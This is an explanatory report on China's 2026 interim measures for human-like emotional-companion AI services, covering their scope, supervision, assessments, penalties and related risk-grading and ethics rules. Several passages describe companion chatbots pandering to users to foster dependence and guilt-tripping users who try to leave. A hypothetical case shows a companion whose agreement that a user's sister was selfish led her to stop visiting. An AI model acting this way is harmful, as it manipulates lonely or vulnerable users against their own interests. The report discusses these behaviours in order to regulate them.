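# China's 2026 rules on human-like AI: graded supervision and the promotion of elderly companionship

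## What are China's 2026 measures on human-like AI?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the measures) are Chinese rules for AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. They restrict these services, for instance by barring companies from making users' dependence on the AI a goal of the service. They also encourage some uses, among them elderly companionship, meaning companion services suited to older people. On the day of release, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, pointed both to growing use in culture, childcare and company for the elderly and to possible harm to minors and risks to people's health and safety (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate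 AI services that offer emotional interaction*).

### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot, or a toy or robot containing one, that people talk to more for company than to get something done. It usually runs on the same kind of language model that answers questions and drafts letters, but it has a persona and a memory and is designed to respond to feelings.

The persona is a written description of a character, including its name, age, past and way of talking. The software sends this description to the model along with the user's messages so that the model replies in character. Sometimes users write the description themselves. Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, had a tool for this. Quartz (2026) reported that Doubao's owner, the technology company ByteDance, would withdraw the tool as the measures took effect.

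A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the provider's software has to store what the user said and feed the relevant pieces back in later. If a widower mentions on Monday that he is having a tooth out on Thursday, a companion with this kind of memory can ask him about it on Friday.

The provider trains or instructs the model to detect the user's mood and respond to it, sometimes before answering the question. In an interview with 钟 (2026), published in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center says AI attracts adolescents because it replies instantly, accepts them unconditionally and never refuses them. Her team surveyed more than 8,500 schoolchildren in 2025 and found that nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them. The media scholar 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, adds that AI responds around the clock, and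 calls the bond that can result "artificial intimacy".

Lawmakers elsewhere use much the same features. According to the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, New York's statute defines AI companions by personalised memory, unprompted emotional exchange and continuing dialogue.

### The definition and its edges

Under Article 2, the measures apply to AI services that simulate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication to offer sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Such a service is called a human-like interactive service, and the organisation or person offering it is a provider. Emotional care, companionship and support all count, whether delivered as text, pictures, sound or video. The measures exclude customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, learning and education, and scientific research,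 where these involve no sustained emotional interaction. A Hong Kong news agency report, 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), reproduces the Chinese wording almost in full, including these exclusions.

Because of that last condition, the exclusion does not cover an AI language tutor that remembers the pupil, greets her as an old friend and spends the evening consoling her about school.

The version that the CAC published for comment in December 2025 (the draft) was a good deal wider:

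| | Draft, 27 December 2025 | Measures, 10 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI imitates | "human" personality, thinking and communication | the same traits of a "natural person" |
| Kind of interaction | emotional interaction | sustained emotional interaction |
| Form | products or services | services |
| Examples in the definition | none | emotional care, companionship, support |
| Exclusions in the definition | none | the five kinds of service above, absent sustained emotional interaction |

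The draft measures arguably covered a bank's chatbot that had a human name and apologised warmly for a lost card. The final measures exclude it by adding the word "sustained". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, treats this word as the dividing line between one-off customer service exchanges, which fall outside the rules, and the long-term emotional companionship that the rules are meant to cover.

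A law column in the Legal Daily (法治日报), *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), compares the measures with China's earlier rules on AI-generated content. Those rules concern finished outputs, which a platform can label, block or delete one at a time. A companion's messages may each be acceptable but together amount to emotional manipulation, which is a reason to draw the line at duration. To catch this, regulators have to look at the relationship and the product design behind it.

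The measures do not settle the meaning of "emotional". In January, the Han Kun lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) remarked in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft's phrase might need clarifying. The final text adds duration and examples, but it gives no test for emotion and no threshold for "sustained", such as a number of days or sessions. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*, that people understand emotion differently, and that the vagueness helps explain why some companies would rather suspend a feature than risk a breach.

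董 and 汪 propose identifying human-like AI services by four signs, not all of which a service would need to show. These are continuing exchanges with the same user, replies that draw on that user's history, responses that go beyond the task to offer comfort or maintain the relationship, and a main purpose other than completing tasks. They would also add typical cases to Article 2, such as AI pets, virtual partners and non-medical emotional counselling. This would make obvious cases easier to classify, but it would help less with a general assistant that most people use for recipes and a few use as a confidant. The assistant's "main purpose" then depends on whether a given user treats it as a tool or a companion.

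It is also unclear who counts as a provider of human-like AI services. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual using AI to provide such services, but the final text has no definition. 董 and 汪 point out that neither version settles whether a firm that only supplies the underlying model for someone else's companion app is also a provider. Article 11's duties on training data make most sense for a firm that trains models, which is some reason to think it might be.

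Lawyers also disagree about whether the measures cover foreign companies. 贾 and 龙 thought that the draft could cover a service offered from abroad to people in China, because its wording defined the scope by where the public is. The final text keeps that wording. But according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures probably do not extend to offshore providers because, unlike China's 2023 rules on generative AI, they contain no express provision on such providers. Each reading has some support, so a foreign company would be unwise to rely on either.

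A service's physical form does not affect whether the measures cover it, but it can make other rules apply too. 段 and colleagues give the example of a care robot for the elderly with a lifelike face. It interacts emotionally, presents a personality and moves about a room, and no single set of specialised rules covers all three. Draft rules on digital humans apply to the face, a set of standards for humanoid robots applies to the body, and an ethics review may apply to the whole robot. They add that plain text or voice can attract users more strongly than a physical form, because users imagine the missing person for themselves.

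### The five issuing bodies

The CAC issued the measures jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Article 4 puts the CAC in charge of coordination and leaves the others to act within their existing responsibilities. It does not specify what those are, so each agency's role must partly be inferred.

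The CAC, MIIT, the police and the market regulator signed the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). All of them except the market regulator signed the rules on deep synthesis (media that AI generates or alters), 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). The NDRC signed neither, but it signed the 2023 measures on generative AI.

The planning agency's involvement suggests that the government regards companions as an industry to develop as well as a hazard. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already called in August 2025 for faster development of "companion-type" AI applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) records that the NDRC and MIIT joined the CAC again in May 2026 to issue opinions on AI agents. The title of those opinions pairs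 regulated use with innovation. The penalty clause in the measures also fits this reading. In the full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the clause names the NDRC among the bodies that punish breaches under existing laws, but not among those that impose the measures' own sanctions.

MIIT both promotes the technology industry and sets standards for it, including those for humanoid robots. The police have powers over fraud and threats to life, which matter when a lonely person with savings has come to trust an AI. The market regulator normally handles consumer protection and advertising, which here could include claims made about companion robots. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in a Legal Daily (法治日报) interview, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), that sellers of these robots should not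 promise to replace family affection or cure loneliness.

Neither the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees care services for the elderly, nor the National Health Commission signed the measures. Their absence has limited significance, because Article 4 leaves room for "other relevant departments" and Article 31 also subjects health services to their own regulators' rules. Still, the bodies that put elderly companionship into the text were internet, industry and law-enforcement bodies rather than those with expertise in old age.

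### Legal rank and timetable

Zhang classes the measures as departmental rules, which ministries issue and which rank below both the laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee and the administrative regulations issued by the State Council. Departmental rules bind providers, but a ministry may use them only to carry out higher law and may not create duties that have no basis in it. The measures therefore open by citing the higher law they rest on, which 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, list as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. China has no general AI statute to cite, as 贾 and 龙 observe. The measures' rank also limits the penalties. Where higher law provides penalties, those apply; otherwise, the penalties are warnings, suspensions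 and fairly small fines.

The advantage of the form is speed. 张 and 蔡 describe the measures as a new case of "small, fast, agile" lawmaking, and Xue describes governance in slices, with rules made for one use of AI at a time. The new measures add to the earlier rules, and Latham & Watkins stress that providers of companions must still comply with those on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

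The CAC published the draft alone on 27 December 2025 and invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室 [the CAC's Chinese name], 2025). Eleven weeks after that deadline, the five bodies issued the final text as their Order No. 21, which gave providers a little over three months to prepare. The measures took effect 200 days after the draft was published.

Although the measures are titled "interim", Article 32 sets a starting date and no end date. The generative AI measures of 2023, also titled "interim", are still in force.

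### Two clauses: supervision and encouragement

Under Article 3, the state encourages innovation in human-like interactive services and applies "inclusive and prudent, classified and graded supervision" to them. "Inclusive and prudent" (*baorong shenshen*) is a Chinese policy formula for letting a new industry develop while regulators watch for risks. "Classified and graded" means sorting services by type and level of risk, and setting duties to match. Some English versions omit part of the phrase. Jiang's "prudent and tiered regulation", for example, leaves out "inclusive", and with it the promise to let the industry develop.

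The draft of Article 3 ended with the aim of preventing abuse and loss of control. The final version replaces that phrase with the aim that the services develop "upward and towards good", and its opening now gives equal weight to development and security. These changes may be a softening. But the new opening and the supervision formula match almost word for word the principle behind the 2023 generative AI measures, as the official question-and-answer on those measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, shows. The drafters may just have used the standard wording, in which case Article 3 is not evidence of a special tolerance for companions.

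Under Article 6, the state encourages providers to "expand in an orderly way" into cultural dissemination, childcare, elderly companionship and support for groups with special needs, according to the Chinese wording in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. The draft named only culture and the elderly. Article 3 does not assign a risk grade to any of the four fields, and Article 6 does not exempt them from the rest of the measures.

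## Which services face stricter supervision?

Article 3 provides for classified and graded supervision, but the measures do not list service types or set out a scale of risk. Providers must work out how strictly regulators will treat them from articles on users' ages, new functions, health advice and audience size. As the measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that regulators still had to refine their supervision and develop supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A national standard for grading risk exists only in draft. 董 and 汪 warn that grading may become a formality if its criteria are too abstract to distinguish one companion's risks from another's.

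### Where "inclusive and prudent" comes from

董 and 汪 recount that the formula began as a way of supervising new industries and business models. In August 2019 the general office of the State Council applied it to the platform economy, meaning businesses such as ride-hailing apps and online marketplaces. The office told regulators to give new business models an "observation period" while their effects were still unclear, but to supervise strictly where a model could do serious harm. By 2023, Article 3 of the generative AI measures had combined the formula with "classified and graded".

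董 and 汪 take "inclusive and prudent" to mean that regulators should close the gap between what companies know about their technology and what officials know, for example by letting companies test products in a sandbox. They also take it to mean that duties should be proportionate, neither too heavy for the technology nor too light for the danger. Where safety and industrial growth cannot be reconciled, 董 and 汪 would put safety first, though Article 3 does not rank the two.

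The final generative AI measures and the final companion rules both provide for inclusive and prudent supervision, but that wording is a poor guide to how severe a set of rules will be. PwC (2023) pointed out, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, that the final generative AI measures dropped the fines in their draft. The harshest penalty in the CAC's draft of the companion rules was suspension of a service, and the final text added fines.

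### The gradation in the articles

A Zhejiang Daily commentary, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), takes "classified and graded" to mean the distinction between companions and excluded tools such as customer service. When only the draft existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the rules' burden would depend heavily on whether they covered just companions or virtually all chatbots. The distinction matters a great deal, but it creates only two classes, and everything from a talking toy to a virtual girlfriend falls into the same one.

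Within that class, duties do vary. Reading the articles together gives something like this:

| Situation | What the provider must do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| No sustained emotional interaction | Nothing under the measures; other AI rules may apply | 2 |
| Any human-like interactive service | Meet the general duties, including AI labels, two-hour reminders and easy exit | 8–13, 16, 18–21 |
| A user seems over-dependent | Remind the user prominently that the replies come from AI | 18 |
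| A user is in extreme distress or danger | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; in grave cases, intervene and alert a contact | 13 |
| The user is a minor | Offer no virtual relatives or partners; provide a minors' mode | 14, 17 |
| The user is an older person | Give guidance, risk warnings and help | 15 |
| The service extends to health or finance | Follow those sectors' rules as well | 31 |
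| Launch, major change, large audience or security risk | Carry out a security assessment | 22–23 |

Most of these rows depend on who the user is or what is happening to them, and hardly any depend on the kind of companion the company sells. A company that offers nightly poetry recitals has the same duties to an adult user as one that offers a jealous virtual husband, even though the second product seems far more likely to create emotional dependence.

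### Duties on every provider

Article 8 bans content such as material that glorifies suicide or coaxes personal information out of users. It also bans emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, or pandering to them in ways that create dependence.

The wording of the ban on pandering leaves some doubt about what a regulator must prove. The Japanese translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 describes a sequence: the provider panders to users, this induces dependence or addiction, and their real relationships suffer. The English version in Economic Information Daily lists pandering, inducing dependence and undermining relationships as alternatives, any of which would be a breach. The Chinese text seems closer to the Japanese version, which would make a breach harder to prove. Pandering is also a problem to measure, and in the Legal Daily (法治日报), 马宇菲 asks how a technical standard could make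 "excessive" pandering testable.

Article 10 bars providers from offering a service with the goal of making users dependent, replacing their social lives or controlling their minds. Providers must be able to warn of over-dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. Safety measures must be running when the functions they cover launch.

Article 9 requires internal systems for checking algorithms, reviewing ethics, managing content and handling emergencies. Content-management staff and technology must suit the service's type, scale and users, and this is the only general duty that expressly grows with the service. A start-up with 2,000 users can therefore have a smaller team than a company with two million. The article sets no ratio, so each company has to judge what is enough.

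At registration, users must supply their age and, where necessary, details of a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must then watch for signs of danger while respecting privacy. If a user shows extreme emotion, the AI must promptly produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly says that they will harm themselves, the provider must intervene to help and contact the guardian or emergency contact. The CAC's draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. The final version doesn't specify the form of help, which costs small companies less but leaves users less certain of what help they will get.

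The data rules also apply to all services. Users can copy and delete their chat histories, and a provider needs separate consent before it trains models on sensitive personal information from those chats. 段 and colleagues expect the consent requirement to disrupt the common industry practice of using the data unless the user opts out.

Article 18 requires providers to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. They must also show a reminder, in the chat or in a pop-up window, after every two hours of continuous use. The draft would have told users to pause, but the final text asks only that they be mindful of the time. It does not define how long a break must be to end "continuous" use.

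Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. In both the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 and the Chinese wording that 钟 reports, the reminder is in a separate sentence without that condition, so it most likely applies to every user.

Platforms can add reminders easily, but users can just as easily ignore them. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that installing pop-ups and a minors' mode is not enough to fulfil a platform's duty. He would also look at whether the product's design encourages people to use it for longer, and whether the company acts effectively once it detects a risk.

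Article 19 requires services to let users end a session easily, with an on-screen control, a spoken command or a keyword, and to stop promptly when they do. The draft applied this duty only to emotional companionship. The final text extends it to all human-like interactive services and adds voice control, which matters for toys and speakers without a screen.

*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (辛, Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) cites foreign research showing that chatbots may make users feel guilty when they try to leave. A provider has probably broken Article 19 if a user types "good night" and her companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her and asks for one more story. 崔靖梓, a postdoctoral researcher in law at Beijing Institute of Technology, proposes in the Legal Daily (法治日报) that regulators explicitly list forbidden design practices,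 including making users feel guilty for leaving and promising an exclusive relationship in ways that lead them to spend irrationally. Inspectors could check services against such a list, and users could cite it.

崔 also wants regulators to set levels of protection according to the user's condition. Ordinary users would get labels and reminders, over-dependent users stronger reminders and encouragement to see other people, and users in crisis immediate help. Articles 13 and 18 already contain much of this scheme, but no rule for deciding when a user has moved to a higher level. For that, 崔 suggests continuous monitoring, with human review to correct the software's mistakes. Because a company can detect loneliness only by examining what lonely people tell it, he would limit the data companies collect for this purpose to what protection requires.

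### Stricter rules for minors

The rules are most clearly stricter for services offered to minors. Article 14 forbids providers to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, even with a parent's permission. Providers need the consent of a parent or guardian to offer other human-like interactive services to children under 14.

The draft would have required a guardian's consent before any minor used an emotional companionship service, but it did not ban particular roles. Under the final rules, a 16-year-old cannot have an AI boyfriend even if her parents approve, but she can talk to an AI hiking companion without asking them. It is less clear whether she can have an AI "best friend", because the ban covers intimate relationships beyond the two examples it names.

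Providers must also build a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of real life. The mode must let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors. They must then switch those users to this mode or take other measures that state rules provide for, and offer a way to appeal. The draft required the switch for anyone the provider suspected of being a minor. The final text refers to users the provider identified as minors, which should affect fewer adults by mistake but may miss more teenagers.

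Providers also need a parent's or guardian's consent to process the personal information of a child under 14, and they must audit how they handle minors' information, either themselves or through a specialist firm.

Article 15 sets separate duties towards older users. Users who are neither minors nor elderly are treated simply as adults, which 董 and 汪 regard as a serious gap. A man of 40 with severe depression or an intellectual disability gets no special protection until he shows signs of over-dependence or crisis, whereas a healthy man of 75 gets it from the start. They note that China's Civil Code considers mental condition as well as age when determining legal capacity, and that the EU's AI Act also recognises disability and social or economic hardship as sources of vulnerability. They would add mental condition to the criteria for special protection. Providers would then have to collect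 or infer very sensitive information about their users, and 董 and 汪 accept that mishandling it could lead to privacy breaches and discrimination.

### Health, finance and ethics review

Article 31 requires human-like interactive services that extend to health, finance or similar fields to follow those fields' own rules as well. A company therefore cannot avoid medical or financial regulation by having a friendly character give the advice, though the article creates no new duty. The CAC's draft also listed legal services as an example, but the final text does not.

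The closest thing to a named high-risk category is in separate rules on ethics review of AI, which ten government departments issued in spring 2026. According to 段 and colleagues, these rules require outside experts to review three kinds of AI development after the organisation's own review. One kind is human-machine integrated systems that strongly affect behaviour, mood, or life and health, and the lawyers think a companion robot may fall directly into it. Developers can skip the expert review if another registration or approval procedure already makes ethics a condition. It is not yet clear whether the companion rules' filing and assessment procedures do so.

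### How the security assessment works

A security assessment is the provider's own examination of its service, which it writes up and sends to the provincial office of the CAC. Under Article 22, a provider must carry one out:

- when it launches a human-like interactive service or adds related functions;
- when new technology brings about a major change in the service;
- when the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
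- when a security risk may affect national security, the public interest or the like;
- in other circumstances that the CAC and related departments specify.

The CAC or one of its provincial offices can also order an assessment directly.

Launch is the most important trigger for an assessment because it applies to every service. China's earlier AI rules required assessments only from services with "public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", as the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. That test suits a video platform that can spread a rumour to millions, but it fits less well with a widow's private conversations with an AI companion, where the danger is to the widow herself.

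Article 23 requires the provider to examine its safety measures, its handling of training data, and how well the service recognises and responds to users in extreme states. The provider must also examine the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, the protections for minors and older people, its handling of complaints, and whether it has fixed any serious problems already found. An official would learn more about dependence from the data on age and time spent than from written safety policies, for example if users over 70 averaged four hours a night.

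The provider then submits its report. The measures do not establish a licence or a pass mark, and they set no deadline for the provincial office to reply. The office may share the report with other departments. Under Article 27, it must review the reports on paper every year and verify the facts. If it finds that a provider has not carried out an assessment as required, it orders a new one by a set date, and it can inspect the company on site if it sees a need.

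Even a companion with 50 users needs an assessment at launch, so the size thresholds matter most for services that were already running when the measures took effect. Such a service needs an assessment if it has 100,000 monthly users, even if it has had no launch or new function since then. The thresholds could also apply to a general assistant that gradually became a confidant to many people, even though the company added no function.

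A new companion service that reaches a user threshold seems to have to repeat its assessment. Latham & Watkins describe the duty as arising "upon reaching" the threshold, but the article refers to having that many users and does not specify how often a service above the threshold must assess itself again. The provider covers the same topics as before, and users gain no further protection. Repeating the assessment is useful because growth brings in people the company did not plan for, but it hardly amounts to a separate grade of supervision.

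User numbers are also a rough measure of danger. An app with 90,000 monthly users, many of them recently bereaved and talking to imitations of their dead spouses, would fall below the active-user threshold, while a cartoon parrot app with 110,000 would exceed it. An app with a million registered users would meet the registered-user threshold even if almost all of them had stopped using it. The final rules kept both thresholds from the draft.

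### From app-store checks to fines

App stores are the first to enforce the rules. Article 25 requires them to check an app's security assessment and filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. In practice, a company that wants to reach users through a store needs its assessment before launch. A companion that runs on a website, or inside a robot sold in a shop, may never go through this check.

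Algorithm filing is a separate procedure in which a company registers information about its algorithm with the CAC. Article 26 requires providers to file under the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, report changes, and cancel the filing when they stop providing the service. The CAC's offices check the filings every year.

It is unclear whether every companion service has to file. Article 26 makes no exception, but the older rules it refers to require filing only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Latham & Watkins advise clients to consider updating a filing where those rules require one, which suggests that some providers don't have to file. A small company would be safer asking its provincial office than assuming it is exempt.

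Officials can summon a company's legal representative or main person in charge if they find a relatively large safety risk or if an incident has occurred. This meeting, known as *yuetan*, is a formal warning rather than a penalty, and the company must then remove the danger. A provider that discovers a major risk itself must also act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep records.

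Under Article 30, where existing laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. In the meantime, they can order it to suspend new registrations or other services. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop providing the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). If the breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine can be 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

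These maximum fines are the highest that a 2021 State Council notice allows departmental rules to set, and the notice reserves the higher one for cases such as harm to life or health. For a company with millions of paying users, 200,000 yuan is a minor expense, and an order to close the service is the more serious threat. Fines increase when a provider refuses to comply, the violation is serious or someone is injured. The limits are the same for services of every size and type.

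Injured users may be able to claim compensation through the courts. The measures do not specify compensation, but 崔 argues in the Legal Daily (法治日报) that judges could use the measures' duties on risk detection and intervention to decide whether a provider took proper care. In cases about misuse of personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The user still has to prove the damage and its cause, which is hard when the company holds the chat logs and technical records. 崔 therefore wants courts to be able to use evidence from regulators' investigations.

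### A companion app that grows

Suppose that in September 2026 a company in Hangzhou launches Evening Tea, a companion app for older people that remembers their grandchildren's names and discusses opera with them. At launch, the company carries out a security assessment, sends the report to Zhejiang's provincial office of the CAC and shows the app store that it has done so. By November the app has 80,000 monthly active users and 300,000 registered users. All the general duties and the duties towards older users already apply in full, even though elderly companionship is a promoted use.

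Over the winter the app reaches 120,000 monthly users. This puts it above the 100,000-user threshold, so the company prepares another assessment with new figures on users' ages and hours of use. Under Article 9 the company may also need more content staff. Mr Chen, who is 78 and talks to the app every evening, notices no difference, because he had the same protections when the app had 80,000 users.

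The company then adds medication advice. The companion reminds Mr Chen to take his blood-pressure tablet and, when he says he forgot yesterday's, tells him whether to take two today. This probably counts as a new function, which would require an assessment even if the app still had 80,000 users. Article 31 also becomes relevant. A reminder to follow the doctor's prescription may not be a health service, but telling a patient how to change his dose looks much more like one, and the measures do not define the boundary. The company has to check the health authorities' rules before it switches the function on. It should also find out whether the ethics rules require an expert review, since the app now influences both Mr Chen's mood and his treatment.

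If Mr Chen took two tablets on the app's advice and ended up in hospital, regulators would first look for a penalty in the health services laws. If they found none and the company had broken the measures, they could order it to correct the fault or, in a serious case, stop the service. Because his health had suffered, the fine could reach 200,000 yuan, whether the app had 80,000 users or 120,000.

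## How is the risk of an AI service to be graded?

On 15 July 2026, the day the measures took effect, China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications. The draft comes closest to supplying the scale of risk that Article 3 lacks. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, says it sets out steps for classifying applications. It covers AI in general, including companions. Separate rules, in force since April, require some AI projects to undergo an ethics review by outside experts.

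### Five levels of risk

China Briefing (2026) explains that, under the draft, the developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself) and its capability and autonomy. The company then estimates how likely the risks are and how bad the consequences would be. The resulting risk level is low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major.

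If parts of the assessment point to different levels, the strictest one applies to the whole application. For example, a companion application that regularly talks users out of seeing their friends would be graded on that behavior, even if its data security were excellent. The company also has to reassess the application over time.

An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and the risks that follow from it, and ethics. Conventional cybersecurity standards deal with leaks and break-ins, which are a small part of what can go wrong with an AI companion. The cognition and ethics domains could include emotional dependence.

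Evening Tea, the invented companion app from Hangzhou, might be classified like this at three stages of its development:

| | Chat only | With medication advice | In a robot that hands out tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Company at home | Healthcare as well | Healthcare as well |
| Task | Generating content | Supporting decisions | Controlling something by itself |
| Autonomy | Starts conversations | Starts conversations | Acts in the room |
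| Likely worst risk | Emotional dependence | A wrong dose | A wrong dose that nobody checks |

The chat-only version is the hardest to grade. Some lonely users will probably come to depend on it, but the consequences could range from missing a few card games to breaking with their families completely. The company could argue for "general" and a sceptical inspector for "major". Medication advice is easier to grade, because a double dose of blood-pressure tablets can put someone in hospital. That risk would set the grade for the whole app, though the company could lower the grade by removing the medication advice. China Briefing advises companies to design products for a target level from the start, since changing a live product costs far more.

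Grading risk by likelihood and severity works better for an error such as a wrong dose than for dependence, which builds up over months. In the Legal Daily (法治日报), 崔靖梓 argues that a single static assessment cannot capture how a user's trust and reliance grow. The draft's reassessments could help, provided companies examine what has happened to long-standing users as well as what has changed in the software.

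### Status and legal force

Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists the standard as in consultation. Both that tracker and China Briefing give 13 September 2027 as the comment deadline. China Briefing infers from the 14-month window that the committee expects substantial input from industry. The year may be an error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release. If so, the comment period is already over and a final text could come much sooner.

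Even the final text would probably not bind anyone directly, because national standards of this type are usually "recommended", meaning that companies adopt them voluntarily. But according to China Briefing, regulators often use them as a benchmark when judging whether a company has complied with binding law, such as the Personal Information Protection Law.

Nothing formally connects the five levels to the measures. The measures came out three months before the draft standard, and they encourage work on "relevant standards" only in general terms, as 郭 reports. A provider's security assessment does not have to include a grade. Unless the CAC changes this, the provider of a companion graded "major" will have the same duties as the provider of one graded "low".

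China Briefing suggests that regulators might later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades. State-owned companies and regulated sectors may require conformity with the grading standard in their tenders before the law requires it, so a state-owned care-home operator could refuse to buy a companion graded above "general". Grading would also cost money. Agencies reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan to handle a single generative AI filing, and China Briefing expects a final standard to create more business in testing and certification. A start-up facing a bill of that size would pay about as much as the lower range of fines under the measures.

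### Ethics review by outside experts

The Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and eight other departments issued the ethics review rules on a trial basis on 2 April 2026. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, the science ministry coordinates, while MIIT and the other authorities implement and supervise.

The system relies mainly on organisations reviewing themselves. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this principle to China's general ethics review rules of 2023. Companies, universities and medical institutions that work on AI should set up ethics committees. They can also commission reviews from specialised local centres, which helps small companies. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* notes that a centre may not both review and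 re-examine the same project.

Reviewers look at human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, responsibility and privacy. 段 and colleagues consider wellbeing and controllability the most important for emotional AI. Reviewers would ask whether the algorithm could damage users' mental health and whether emotional manipulation could get out of control.

The competent authority organises a further review by outside experts for some projects. The list covers the development of human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, mood or health, of algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

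A companion robot for older people could need this review because of its effect on their emotions. If it also decides by itself when to hand out pills or call an ambulance, it could need the review as a highly autonomous decision-making system too.

The case for including a chat app on the list is weaker. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, also uses the phrase "human-machine fusion systems", which suggests a brain implant or a powered exoskeleton more than a chat app. But an app can affect a widower's mood as strongly as a robot can, and effects on mood are one reason for the list. Whether the app is included may therefore depend on whether an official follows the list's wording or its purpose. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as "development", since a start-up that only adds a persona and a memory to another company's model could argue that it has not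 developed the system.

A provider would probably struggle to argue that its security assessment and algorithm filing exempt it from the expert review. 段 and colleagues consider this exemption possible if those procedures include ethics requirements. Article 9 requires an internal system for ethics review, but the provincial office receives the security assessment without having to approve it, and no article makes passing an ethics review a condition of filing.

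Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that an earlier draft of the ethics rules would have required follow-up reviews at least every six months for projects that needed outside experts, and generally every 12 months for others. If the final rules keep the six-month interval, experts will review a listed companion twice as often as the CAC's offices check its security assessment.

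Enforcement may vary by region at first. In May, MIIT launched a pilot programme for ethics review in the provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as one of the growing risks that prompted the programme.

### Measuring "excessive" pandering

Grading or reviewing an AI companion requires evidence of how it affects its users. Article 8 bans "excessive" pandering, but 马宇菲 (Ma Yufei), a postdoctoral researcher at Renmin University of China's law school, writes in the Legal Daily (法治日报) that there is no accepted way to measure it. Engineers can count hours of use, exchanges per day, the proportion of emotional words and the share of use at night. 马 considers these indirect signs that cannot establish whether a service panders too much.

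The usual counts could mislead. Suppose Mr Chen, the Evening Tea user, sleeps badly and chats for two hours after midnight, but plays cards with his neighbours every afternoon. Another user chats for 15 minutes a day and has stopped visiting her sister because the companion agreed that the sister was selfish. Every count would flag Mr Chen but not the second user.

According to 马, standards then require procedures that an inspector can verify, such as a time reminder or a limit on use at night, and leave the pandering itself unmeasured. Even a standard that measured pandering well might have little legal force. 马 finds only one mandatory national standard that bears on human-like services, GB 45438-2025, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Courts usually use recommended standards as a guide to how much care a company should have taken, but do not treat them as legal duties.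 So even a detailed standard, the kind most useful to an engineer, cannot compel a company to follow it if it is only recommended.

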